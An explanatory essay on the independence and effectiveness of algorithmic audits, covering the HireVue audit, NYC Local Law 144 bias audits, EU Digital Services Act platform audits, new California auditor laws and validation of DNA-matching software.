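A company that hires an auditor usually controls much of what outsiders learn. It chooses and pays the auditor, agrees the scope with her, decides which files she can open, and often decides who may read her report. Even an honest and competent auditor may therefore produce an audit that suits the company.

### How dependence arises

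Suppose three firms offer to audit a hiring tool, and one is known for lenient work. A vendor that wants a clean report will hire that firm, and the other two will have to become more lenient or lose business, even if nobody takes a bribe. Something similar happens with car inspections. *Outsider Oversight* cites research showing that car owners who can choose an inspector pick lenient ones and tend not to return to emissions-testing stations that gave them a bad result.

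In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central pool than when the firms they audited paid them. The hope of future work can also make audits less reliable. Financial auditors did worse audits for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them. The energy company Enron, whose accounts overstated profits by $1.5 billion, paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting.

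Auditors also become more lenient as they get to know a client, according to a study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers. Replacing auditors regularly might help, but new auditors need time to learn how a company works, and the evidence on rotation is mixed.

Companies can influence an audit without touching the fee. One analysis of monitoring by the accounting firm PwC found that its audits had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Some companies also want to review the report before anyone else sees it. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing firm Parity, has turned down work on those terms, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*

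Most companies don't have to hire an auditor. O'Neil told The Markup that lawyers often advise against hiring her, because a company that learns of a fault it can't fix loses "plausible deniability". A strict auditor therefore competes with lenient auditors and with the option of no audit.

### The HireVue audit

The audit of HireVue by O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, shows how several of these pressures can combine. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, in which employers screened people at the start of their careers. Candidates answered interview questions on video and played psychometric games. The software scored them on eight qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork, and ranked them. The top candidates went on to an interview, the bottom ones were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

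ORCAA did the audit in April and May 2020. It read HireVue's documents and interviewed staff, a client and groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It put their concerns into an ethical matrix, then worked with HireVue on a list of fixes. It concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

The report acknowledges the audit's limits. ORCAA left out HireVue's custom assessments, which might predict sales or job performance. It considered validity only in the narrow sense of whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. It relied on HireVue's own account of which fixes the company had finished. It also described the use it had audited as "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business.

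HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", explained much of the difference, and minority candidates gave them more often. HireVue started scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how many videos went to a human. But the report doesn't give the scores those candidates then received, so readers can't tell whether the change helped or hurt them.

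HireVue (2021) announced the result in a press release that January. ORCAA had written "The assessments work as advertised", referring to the ones it had audited. HireVue quoted this as "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised", which a reader could easily take to mean all of HireVue's assessments. HireVue said that the audit concerned early-career hiring, but called this a "representative use case", which ORCAA had specifically declined to do.

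In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Alex Engler accuses HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's audit and putting the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. He also objects that ORCAA never independently analysed HireVue's data or models. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems, told The Markup that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into marketing and was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field".

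HireVue replied that it had made the report public and that its press release had specified the scenario. Making the report public doesn't fully answer Engler, because a company can offer a report to everyone and still attach conditions. Even ORCAA's announcement, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), directed readers to HireVue to download the report.

The two sides also disagree about who narrowed the audit. Geiger and colleagues blame HireVue for keeping its most controversial features out. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had been open to any type of audit and hadn't limited access, and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case. ORCAA wrote that it had encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" one. O'Neil said she couldn't comment. Outsiders can't easily settle this without seeing the contract.

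### Audit washing

The HireVue case shows how audit washing can work even when the auditor is honest. The company advertises a broader conclusion than the narrow one the auditor reached, and readers lack the information to tell the difference.

Whether HireVue was guilty of audit washing depends on the assessments that ORCAA didn't examine. If they were biased, the press release helped make them look acceptable. Otherwise, HireVue exaggerated the scope of the audit but didn't hide a bad product. HireVue's chief executive told Fortune that only about 20% of customers used the predictive scoring (*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021), so the finding had little to do with how most customers used HireVue.

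The facial recognition company Clearview AI is a clearer example. It advertised its software as "100% accurate" for every demographic group under the ACLU's test method. But even a perfect accuracy score doesn't address much of the objection to Clearview, which concerns how it collected images of people's faces. That collection led to legal action in California, Illinois and the EU.

A better contract can make audit washing harder. Brookings recommends that the auditor control publication, be paid before delivering the results, have no other financial relationship with the company, and keep the details of the investigation from it. Engler thinks the audit of pymetrics by researchers at Northeastern University came much closer to these terms than the HireVue audit did. The researchers had the source code and data, were paid in advance through a grant, and kept the right to publish.

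*Outsider Oversight* objects that pymetrics helped to frame the study's questions. Researchers also signed an open letter criticising the company for marketing the study as a "third-party audit" even though it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

Engler seems right that the pymetrics audit was the more informative of the two. But Bommasani and colleagues later tested pymetrics positions separately and found adverse impact in many of them. An auditor who has full control over her results can still miss problems outside the questions she agreed to investigate.

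### What auditors say about their own work

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022) asked auditors about these problems. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations who audited algorithms or did related work. They held ten interviews with leading figures and used them to design a survey, which they sent to contacts at all 189 organisations. Of the 152 people who responded, 56 had taken part in an audit, and many of the others were researchers or advocates.

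Respondents agreed on much of the general policy but often not on the details:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Should the law require audits? | 95% said yes: 53% for high-stakes systems only, 42% for all AI systems |
| Should the law require companies to disclose results? | 82% said yes, split between key metrics only (39%) and the full code, methods and results (42%) |
| Should regulation define exactly what an audit involves? | 47% said yes, while 53% preferred standards and guidelines |
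| Who is responsible when a system does harm? | 86% said both the vendor and the client |
| Should one central body regulate audits? | 73% preferred several agencies, each covering its own field |

O'Sullivan wanted a precise definition because she feared a vague duty would attract "disingenuous businesses", but O'Neil feared lawmakers would make the definition too narrow. Accrediting auditors was among the least popular proposals, and 75 respondents ranked it last. Some critics worry that accreditation would become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups.

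The auditors' practice differed from their principles. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several said client confidentiality prevented disclosure. O'Neil said she couldn't demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me". Costanza-Chock and colleagues reply that if the law required every company to disclose, clients would gain nothing by looking for a more discreet auditor.

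Being hired didn't guarantee access. No internal auditors said they lacked the data or technical access they needed, but 58% of commissioned auditors and 50% of outside auditors did. Eighty percent of auditors had recommended changes that the auditee didn't make.

The percentages for particular kinds of auditor are rough because the survey reached only 16 commissioned and 11 outside auditors. Most respondents were in the United States, Britain or the EU. Their support for compulsory audits is less surprising because many of them would get more work or influence from such audits. But the auditors had little reason to exaggerate how seldom they publish, and the missing links support what they said.

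### The case for outside auditors

*Outsider Oversight* argues that policymakers have concentrated too much on audits that companies run or commission. An internal auditor may know the system best, but her employer can ignore her, stop her from publishing or fire her. Google dismissed internal AI researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its products. Internal auditors also tend to worry about customers and regulators. A company that sells software to the police, for example, will pay more attention to the police than to the neighbourhoods they patrol.

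Outsiders sometimes ask questions that even official testers have missed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested facial recognition regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After *Gender Shades* drew attention to the problem, NIST found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than White men. NIST wasn't paid by the companies it tested, but freedom from conflicts of interest didn't ensure that it measured these differences. *Addressing the regulatory gap* similarly argues for including researchers and civil society in EU oversight.

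*Outsider Oversight* compares 13 audit systems from other fields, including organic food, children's products and nursing homes. Ten of them use third-party auditors, broadly defined to include public inspectors and hired private firms. All ten give the auditor access to confidential information. In six, the auditee chooses and pays the auditor. All six require accreditation, and two of them also require rotation. The auditors in the survey may dislike accreditation, but it seems to be the usual condition for letting companies choose who audits them.

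The paper's main proposals are:

- **Someone else chooses or pays.** A regulator or accreditation body could assign auditors, or a central fund could pay them.
- **An oversight board checks the auditors.** It would set standards and discipline auditors who broke them, and could ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal.
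- **A national system collects reports of harm.** Regulators could use the reports to decide which systems to audit first. They would have to adjust for who complains, because people in poorer neighbourhoods often report problems less.
- **Auditors ask narrower questions.** "Does this advertising platform break the Fair Housing Act?" is easier to answer than "Is there bias?"

The first proposal has the best evidence behind it, from the environmental trial. It would work less well when the government is being audited because, for example, a fund controlled by a city is hardly independent in an audit of that city's benefits tool.

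The case for an oversight board is weaker. Brookings notes that the PCAOB has made little use of its powers and that its effect on the market is uncertain. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study in which auditors did better work when the PCAOB could inspect them. But the auditors it couldn't inspect mostly worked for foreign companies, so other differences may explain part of the result.

### Legal threats

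An outside auditor can be sued no matter who pays for the audit. Many websites' terms of service forbid scraping or fake accounts, and an auditor may need both. In the United States she also has to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. A journalist who audits algorithms told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the Act was probably the biggest barrier to the work, because it could make breaking a site's terms a crime.

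In 2020 a federal court ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the Act. The journalist welcomed the courts' direction but said that they remained divided and that the threat of prosecution "constantly hangs as a specter over the work we do".

The ruling also leaves companies free to close an auditor's accounts, sue her for breach of contract, or accuse her of violating users' privacy. *Outsider Oversight* reports that New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist letter, that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and that Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had been watching it. Such a case can stop a small team that can't afford a lawyer, even if the company doesn't win.

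A law could give auditors immunity for tests that meet certain conditions, such as protecting personal data and not disrupting the service. The immunity would have to cover journalists and campaign groups as well as academics, or it would leave out many of the people who have found serious faults. It wouldn't give auditors access to systems behind a login, so they would also need a right of access like the one that Article 40 gives researchers in the EU.

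### Accounting firms and the standards they use

When a law requires companies to hire auditors, many will probably choose firms they already know. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) examines how the "Big Four" accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, could come to dominate the market. In 2017, 497 of the S&P 500 companies used one of the four.

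The large accounting firms have long benefited from audit laws. Two Victorian accountants whose names survive in Deloitte and PwC helped write an 1868 British law that required railways to use a form of accounting their firms specialised in, and both firms became major railway auditors. For more than a century since then, the large firms have resisted laws that would set rules for how they audit.

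Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and it must check for conflicts of interest such as consultancy work on the matters under audit. But a sentence added to the detailed rules after the first draft states that these provisions shouldn't exclude firms that audit the platform's finances. A firm that criticised a platform's recommender system might therefore risk losing a much larger accounting contract.

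The platform also writes the first version of the benchmarks it has to meet. Its compliance staff, who also organise the audit, will probably do this. An auditor who would have preferred a different benchmark can say so, but the rules let her record the result as "positive with comments". For example, if a platform promises to review 80% of reports of illegal content within a week and reviews 82%, it could still get a positive conclusion from an auditor who thinks a day would be a better limit.

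Terzis and colleagues expect platforms and auditors to settle more benchmarks this way each year, until their habits become the industry's standard. Outsiders would have little say, because the auditor decides whether to use information from external sources. Small specialist firms may not change this much, because a large firm that hires one to examine an algorithm still writes the final report, and the specialist will want to be hired again.

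Terzis and colleagues argue from incentives and don't show that any firm has softened a report. Smaller firms aren't obviously more independent, since a start-up with three clients may not survive losing one, while an accounting giant can. Whatever the audit firm's size, the main danger seems to be that companies and their auditors will settle questions of public policy in private.

Formal standards bodies could give more people a say. A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission has published more than 20 AI standards, according to the Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group. But the auditor and her client will often have to turn a general standard into a test and a threshold themselves.

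### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about auditors. The first, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a category of "independent verification organisations". By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them. An organisation must show, for example, that it has technical expertise and that the companies it assesses do not control it.

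The companies can still pay the auditing organisation at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. California has therefore banned the crudest kind of pressure, but the organisation may still want repeat business from the client, which is the pressure that the environmental trial tested.

The text of the law, as given by CalMatters, states that no company has to use one of these organisations, or have an audit, to build or use AI in the state. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Earlier drafts would have given certified companies much stronger protection. The first gave them a defence against claims for injury or damage, and a later one required courts to presume that they had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The final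 wording seems safer, because the earlier drafts would have given companies a strong reason to look for an easy certifier.

The second law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law.

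This definition covers how a company manages its AI, not directly how the AI performs. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined a covered audit as a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for qualities such as safety and reliability. Under the final wording, an auditor might confirm that a vendor has a procedure for testing its hiring score without running the test herself. Researchers and journalists who test a product on their own initiative apparently don't need to register, but the law gives them no access or legal protection.

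Registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

- They can't take on an audit if they have a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest.
- They can't audit their own work, such as a control they designed for the client.
- Nobody can seek or accept a job with the auditee while working on its audit.
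- Nobody can work on the audit if, in the previous 12 months, they had a significant role at the auditee in the matter under audit.

An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the organisation they had audited for 12 months afterwards. The final version apparently allows them to start negotiating for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

The auditor must give the auditee a signed report that describes the results, the limits of the audit and any important gaps in her access. She must keep her evidence for ten years and can't punish employees who report misconduct. These rules could have helped someone check HireVue's claims, but only if they could get the report, which the law doesn't require anyone to publish.

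Unlike other auditors, licensed accountants count as meeting the law's rules on independence and reporting if they follow their profession's own standards. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the matter to the state's accountancy board. This makes practical sense because accountants already have a regulator and a detailed code. But it also gives the large accounting firms much of the freedom to audit by their own rules that Terzis and colleagues say the firms have long wanted.

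The Business Software Alliance opposed SB 813 in a letter in August, shortly before the final amendments. It called the scheme premature because California hadn't yet decided which uses of AI needed an outside audit. It also complained that the bill set no minimum experience for verification organisations and could lead California away from international standards. It warned that companies might feel forced to buy "voluntary" audits in case they were sued.

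The complaint about experience is fair, because the law leaves most of the qualifications for the agency to set. The timing is easier to defend, since a state that required audits first would have to rely on whoever was selling them. The industry group would prefer risk management programmes and impact assessments. These may well be useful, but companies generally carry them out themselves, so they would still be judging their own products.

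The industry wasn't united. OpenAI belongs to the Business Software Alliance, but it and Anthropic both backed the two laws while asking Congress for national rules, according to MLex (2026). Illinois has gone further for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. From 2028, the largest of these developers must have a yearly independent audit and publish a redacted report, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains.

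## Audits required by law: results in New York, the EU and forensic science

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission yearly bias audits of some hiring software, with little guidance on who is qualified to do them. California, by contrast, decided to regulate AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire one. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and American forensic laboratories must test DNA-matching software before using it in criminal cases. Researchers have read many of the resulting reports, and most of what they found is discouraging.

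### Who must audit in New York

New York City enacted its AI hiring law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" has three duties, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). It must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. It must also post a summary of the latest results on its website and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

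These duties fall on employers, although most rent their software. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) explains that the city can regulate local employers but not vendors based elsewhere. As a result, neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's model or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the rules let the auditor decide how to examine the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

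The employer also decides whether the law applies. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could use the same résumé scorer, and only the one that gave the score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how a recruiter weighs a score, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's decision about whether it applies.

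IAPP's *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144*, written during the first round of audits, is sympathetic to the city. It calls specifying an audit's definitions, standards and outputs "a herculean task" and predicts that the first attempt will at least teach other governments something.

### Looking for the audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits from 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching as a job applicant might but without applying.

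| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers also included employers they already knew had posted audits, so 5% is probably too high for employers of this kind. However, the students would have missed any notice that an employer sent only after someone applied.

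The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool isn't covered. It might also have an audit that it prefers not to publish. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many employers failed to comply, a problem that Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

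One employer said it used these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Wright and colleagues count this as a possible benefit, since the law seems to have made some employers ask whether they needed the software. But whether applicants are better off depends on the fairness of the recruiters who replaced the software, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

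The audits that employers posted looked reassuring. The 18 employers had 13 different reports between them, and only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. (The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, but its counts make it nearly 98%.) The tools may have been that fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began looking.

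Interviews with people in the industry support the second explanation. In late 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the research organisation Data & Society studied how the law was working, interviewing 16 experts and practitioners (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues 2024, *Auditing Work*). According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Interviewees also thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. These are impressions, but they come from people who had seen results that the public hadn't.

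Employers have a clear reason to keep a bad result private. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination suit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. The city can't protect an employer from such a suit, so a lawyer could reasonably conclude that risking the fine is safer than publishing.

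Groves and colleagues conclude that the law hasn't effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it doesn't clearly define key terms. Auditors also reported trouble getting the data they needed.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of position. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit. New York City keeps no central collection, and some employers overwrote old reports by posting new ones at the same web address. The researchers looked for 2024 successors to 25 reports from 2023 and found only 13.

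In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier study, because each audit contains many ratios, and most of them can be high even when one is low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

Many of the numbers mean little because of the data used to calculate them. The city lets auditors use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports did so. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so their tests couldn't detect bias in the tool.

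Most reports used records of real applicants, but not necessarily applicants to the employer that posted the report. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools seem to include results from the same analyses. Someone applying to JetBlue can't tell from its report how much of the data came from JetBlue.

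Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change the results. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, the tool selected *s* of them, and there are *x* applicants whose group nobody recorded. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two extremes:

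*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

The lower figure assumes that the tool rejected all the applicants of unknown race, and the upper figure assumes that it selected them all. For example, suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 known Black applicants, the most selected group has a rate of 55%, and 100 applicants didn't state their race. The reported ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.55 = 0.91. But the true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 33% to 67%, which puts the ratio between 0.61 and 1.21.

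By this method, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, which would normally prompt a closer look. The researchers say the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure falls to 28%.

Some reports also broke the city's rules. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer began using the tool, a date the law requires. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as the rules require.

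Companies still advertised the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave passes even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it gave a fail.

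Some auditors are dissatisfied too. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their firm, Eticas, built to carry out the required tests. They report problems with the law's data requirements, metrics and the range of groups it covers.

### Enforcement in New York

The city department relies on complaints to find violations. That works badly when the violation is a failure to tell applicants about the software, because applicants who don't know about it have no reason to complain. Wright and colleagues add that the law doesn't give the department power to investigate on its own initiative and doesn't let applicants sue.

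In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The Comptroller also said that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit (statement reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

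The 17 instances are only potential violations, and null compliance also limits what the Comptroller's staff could conclude from a website. But the staff reviewed the same companies as the department, so the difference in findings probably has more to do with how thoroughly each looked than with the choice of employers. The department has promised more proactive enforcement. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also describes the department's response, but DCI has an interest in the subject because it produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

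New York's audit law was still in effect in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers at Nelson Mullins, compared it with newer rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses of it. New York's law contains no such ban, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is very low, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city also counted on employers' fear of federal investigators, but those investigators are now less likely to act on a low ratio.

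### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU avoided New York's problem with coverage by naming the platforms that have to comply. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, each one must have an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates and protecting minors. The report goes to the European Commission, which can take enforcement action if it finds a breach.

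For *Beyond the Checkbox*, researchers studied four reports from the first round, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. The researchers compared what the auditors did to check three rules:

| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Couldn't get enough evidence that the options had worked throughout the period |
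| No ads based on profiling for users known to be minors | Reported validating how the platform sorts minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating |
| No ads targeted by sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers couldn't choose such categories | Pointed to contracts that made the data controller responsible | Tested whether the system blocked banned keywords |

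The auditors applied the same three rules, but a platform could pass one firm's test and fail another's. If Facebook's setting for recommendations had been easy to find but did nothing, the test EY describes would not have revealed the problem.

Platforms also seem to fare worse when their auditors are candid. KPMG, which audited TikTok, gave negative conclusions where it admitted that it lacked evidence. The other platforms' auditors faced similar difficulties but gave positive conclusions, sometimes without publishing figures to support their claims. Someone who read only the conclusions would think that TikTok had behaved worse, when its auditor may just have been stricter.

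EY may have had better evidence than it published. The researchers saw only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may contain the missing figures. The EU's rules require only that evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable, which leaves much to the auditor's judgement. *Beyond the Checkbox* acknowledges that very detailed rules would suit some platforms badly and might soon be out of date.

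Its main criticism is that the auditors checked a changing system at one moment. They followed ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work whose techniques come from financial auditing. An auditor reads documents, watches procedures, questions managers, seeks confirmation from third parties and repeats some procedures herself. These techniques work well for controls such as a rule that two managers must approve each payment, which will probably operate in July as it did in May. But a platform's recommender keeps learning from its users while engineers adjust it, so a setting that worked in May could have little effect by July.

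The researchers seem to overstate the problem when they call this a limit of traditional auditing that better procedures can't remove. KPMG had to report on a whole period, and it fell short because it couldn't get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made. A platform that kept a full log of changes and ran the same test after each one would give its auditor much more evidence.

The researchers propose adding tests with simulated users, which could run for weeks. Auditors also wouldn't have to rely on what a platform tells them. In an earlier study, TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. But tests with simulated users can't show whether a company has adequate security or a working complaints department, so the researchers want to keep the traditional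 audits.

### Advertising to minors on TikTok

Several of the same researchers then ran a test of this kind. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, examined the ban on showing minors ads based on profiling. They created pairs of TikTok accounts that appeared to be in Germany, one belonging to someone aged 16 or 17 and the other to someone aged 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender and the same interest, which was beauty, fitness or gaming. (They dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because their software labelled its videos badly.)

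On the first day, each account searched for videos on its topic, then watched, liked and saved them. For the next ten days, in December 2025, it spent an hour a day on TikTok's recommendations, watching the videos that matched its topic and skipping the rest. The accounts received 7,095 videos. An AI model used three frames from each video to sort the commercial ones into ads that TikTok was paid to show, promotions the creator had labelled, and promotions without a label. When two researchers checked 113 videos by hand, their classifications matched the model's in 88.5% and 90.3% of cases.

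The table shows how many of the commercial videos matched the account's interest:

| Interest and age | Ads TikTok was paid to show | Creators' and brands' own promotions |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 |
| Beauty, 21 | 2 of 6 | 154 of 240 |
| Fitness, 17 | none shown | 40 of 45 |
| Fitness, 20 | 58 of 301 | 214 of 233 |
| Gaming, 16 | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 |
| Gaming, 21 | 49 of 208 | 82 of 93 |

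Beauty promotions are common on TikTok, so some would match an account's interest by chance. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted a baseline, the share of ads on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. For the 16-year-old interested in beauty, 91.9% of promotions by creators and brands were about beauty, compared with 5.6% (5 of 89) for the other two minors. The difference, which the researchers call the *profiling effect*, was 86 percentage points. For the other two minors, it was 84 and 93 points.

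Solarova and colleagues found no consistent profiling in the ads TikTok was paid to show to minors, and they conclude that it formally complies with the ban. This conclusion rests on only 28 ads. Three of the seven shown to the gaming account matched its interest, a statistically significant difference from the baseline, though the researchers rightly say that the numbers are too small to rely on. It would be safer to conclude that the study found no clear sign of a violation.

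The evidence on the other promotions is much stronger, but it doesn't show that TikTok singles out minors, because the adults' promotions also closely matched their interests. An account that keeps liking beauty videos will get more of them, including sponsored ones. To find out whether TikTok treats commercial videos differently, the researchers would also need to know how often ordinary videos matched each account's interests. Either way, the 16-year-old gets a stream of promotions chosen by profiling, and 223 of the 237 shown to the three minors had no label.

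All this can be legal under the Digital Services Act, which counts something as an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it. The Act's ban on profiling-based advertising to minors therefore doesn't cover a video for which a cosmetics company pays an influencer directly. The Act requires platforms to give creators a way to label such videos, but it doesn't require platforms to correct missing labels. Other EU laws prohibit hidden marketing, but none specifically requires platforms to stop using profiling to show such videos to minors.

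An Article 37 auditor could therefore check TikTok's paid ads thoroughly, correctly report that it follows the rule, and never mention most of the commercial videos that minors see. The outside researchers found the gap because they could choose what to count as an ad. But their test covered only three pairs of new accounts in one country for ten days, and each account had only one interest. They also couldn't see how TikTok decides what to recommend, which an official auditor could at least ask about.

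### Checks before sale under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. Before selling such a system, its provider must show that it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* notes that for some uses an outside "notified body" has to audit the documentation. Providers of hiring tools, however, can do the assessment themselves.

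The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as hiring tools. Even on the original timetable, providers would have had only a few months' experience with them by the end of 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

### DNA-matching software

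Forensic laboratories use *probabilistic genotyping software* to interpret DNA that may come from several people, such as a swab from a shoe. An analyst enters data from the crime scene, the suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the evidence if an unknown person contributed instead

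A likelihood ratio (LR) of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed DNA to the sample than if the suspect did not. An LR below 1 means that the evidence is more probable if the suspect did not contribute. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, said in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories used it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

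Before using the software in criminal cases, a laboratory has to test it in its own setting. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* treats these tests as audits. Since 2020 an American standard, ASB 018, has set out what the tests should include. Much of the pressure to follow it comes from judges, who decide whether a jury may hear the software's results. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with standards, including those from the body that published ASB 018, in favour of admitting the evidence.

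The researchers compared the standard with all five reports they found in a public repository, which came from four laboratories and concerned versions of STRmix. They read each requirement as generously as its wording allowed, and on that reading all five audits complied. Then they used the standard and its official factsheet to work out what each stage of an audit was supposed to achieve, and found that the audits repeatedly fell short:

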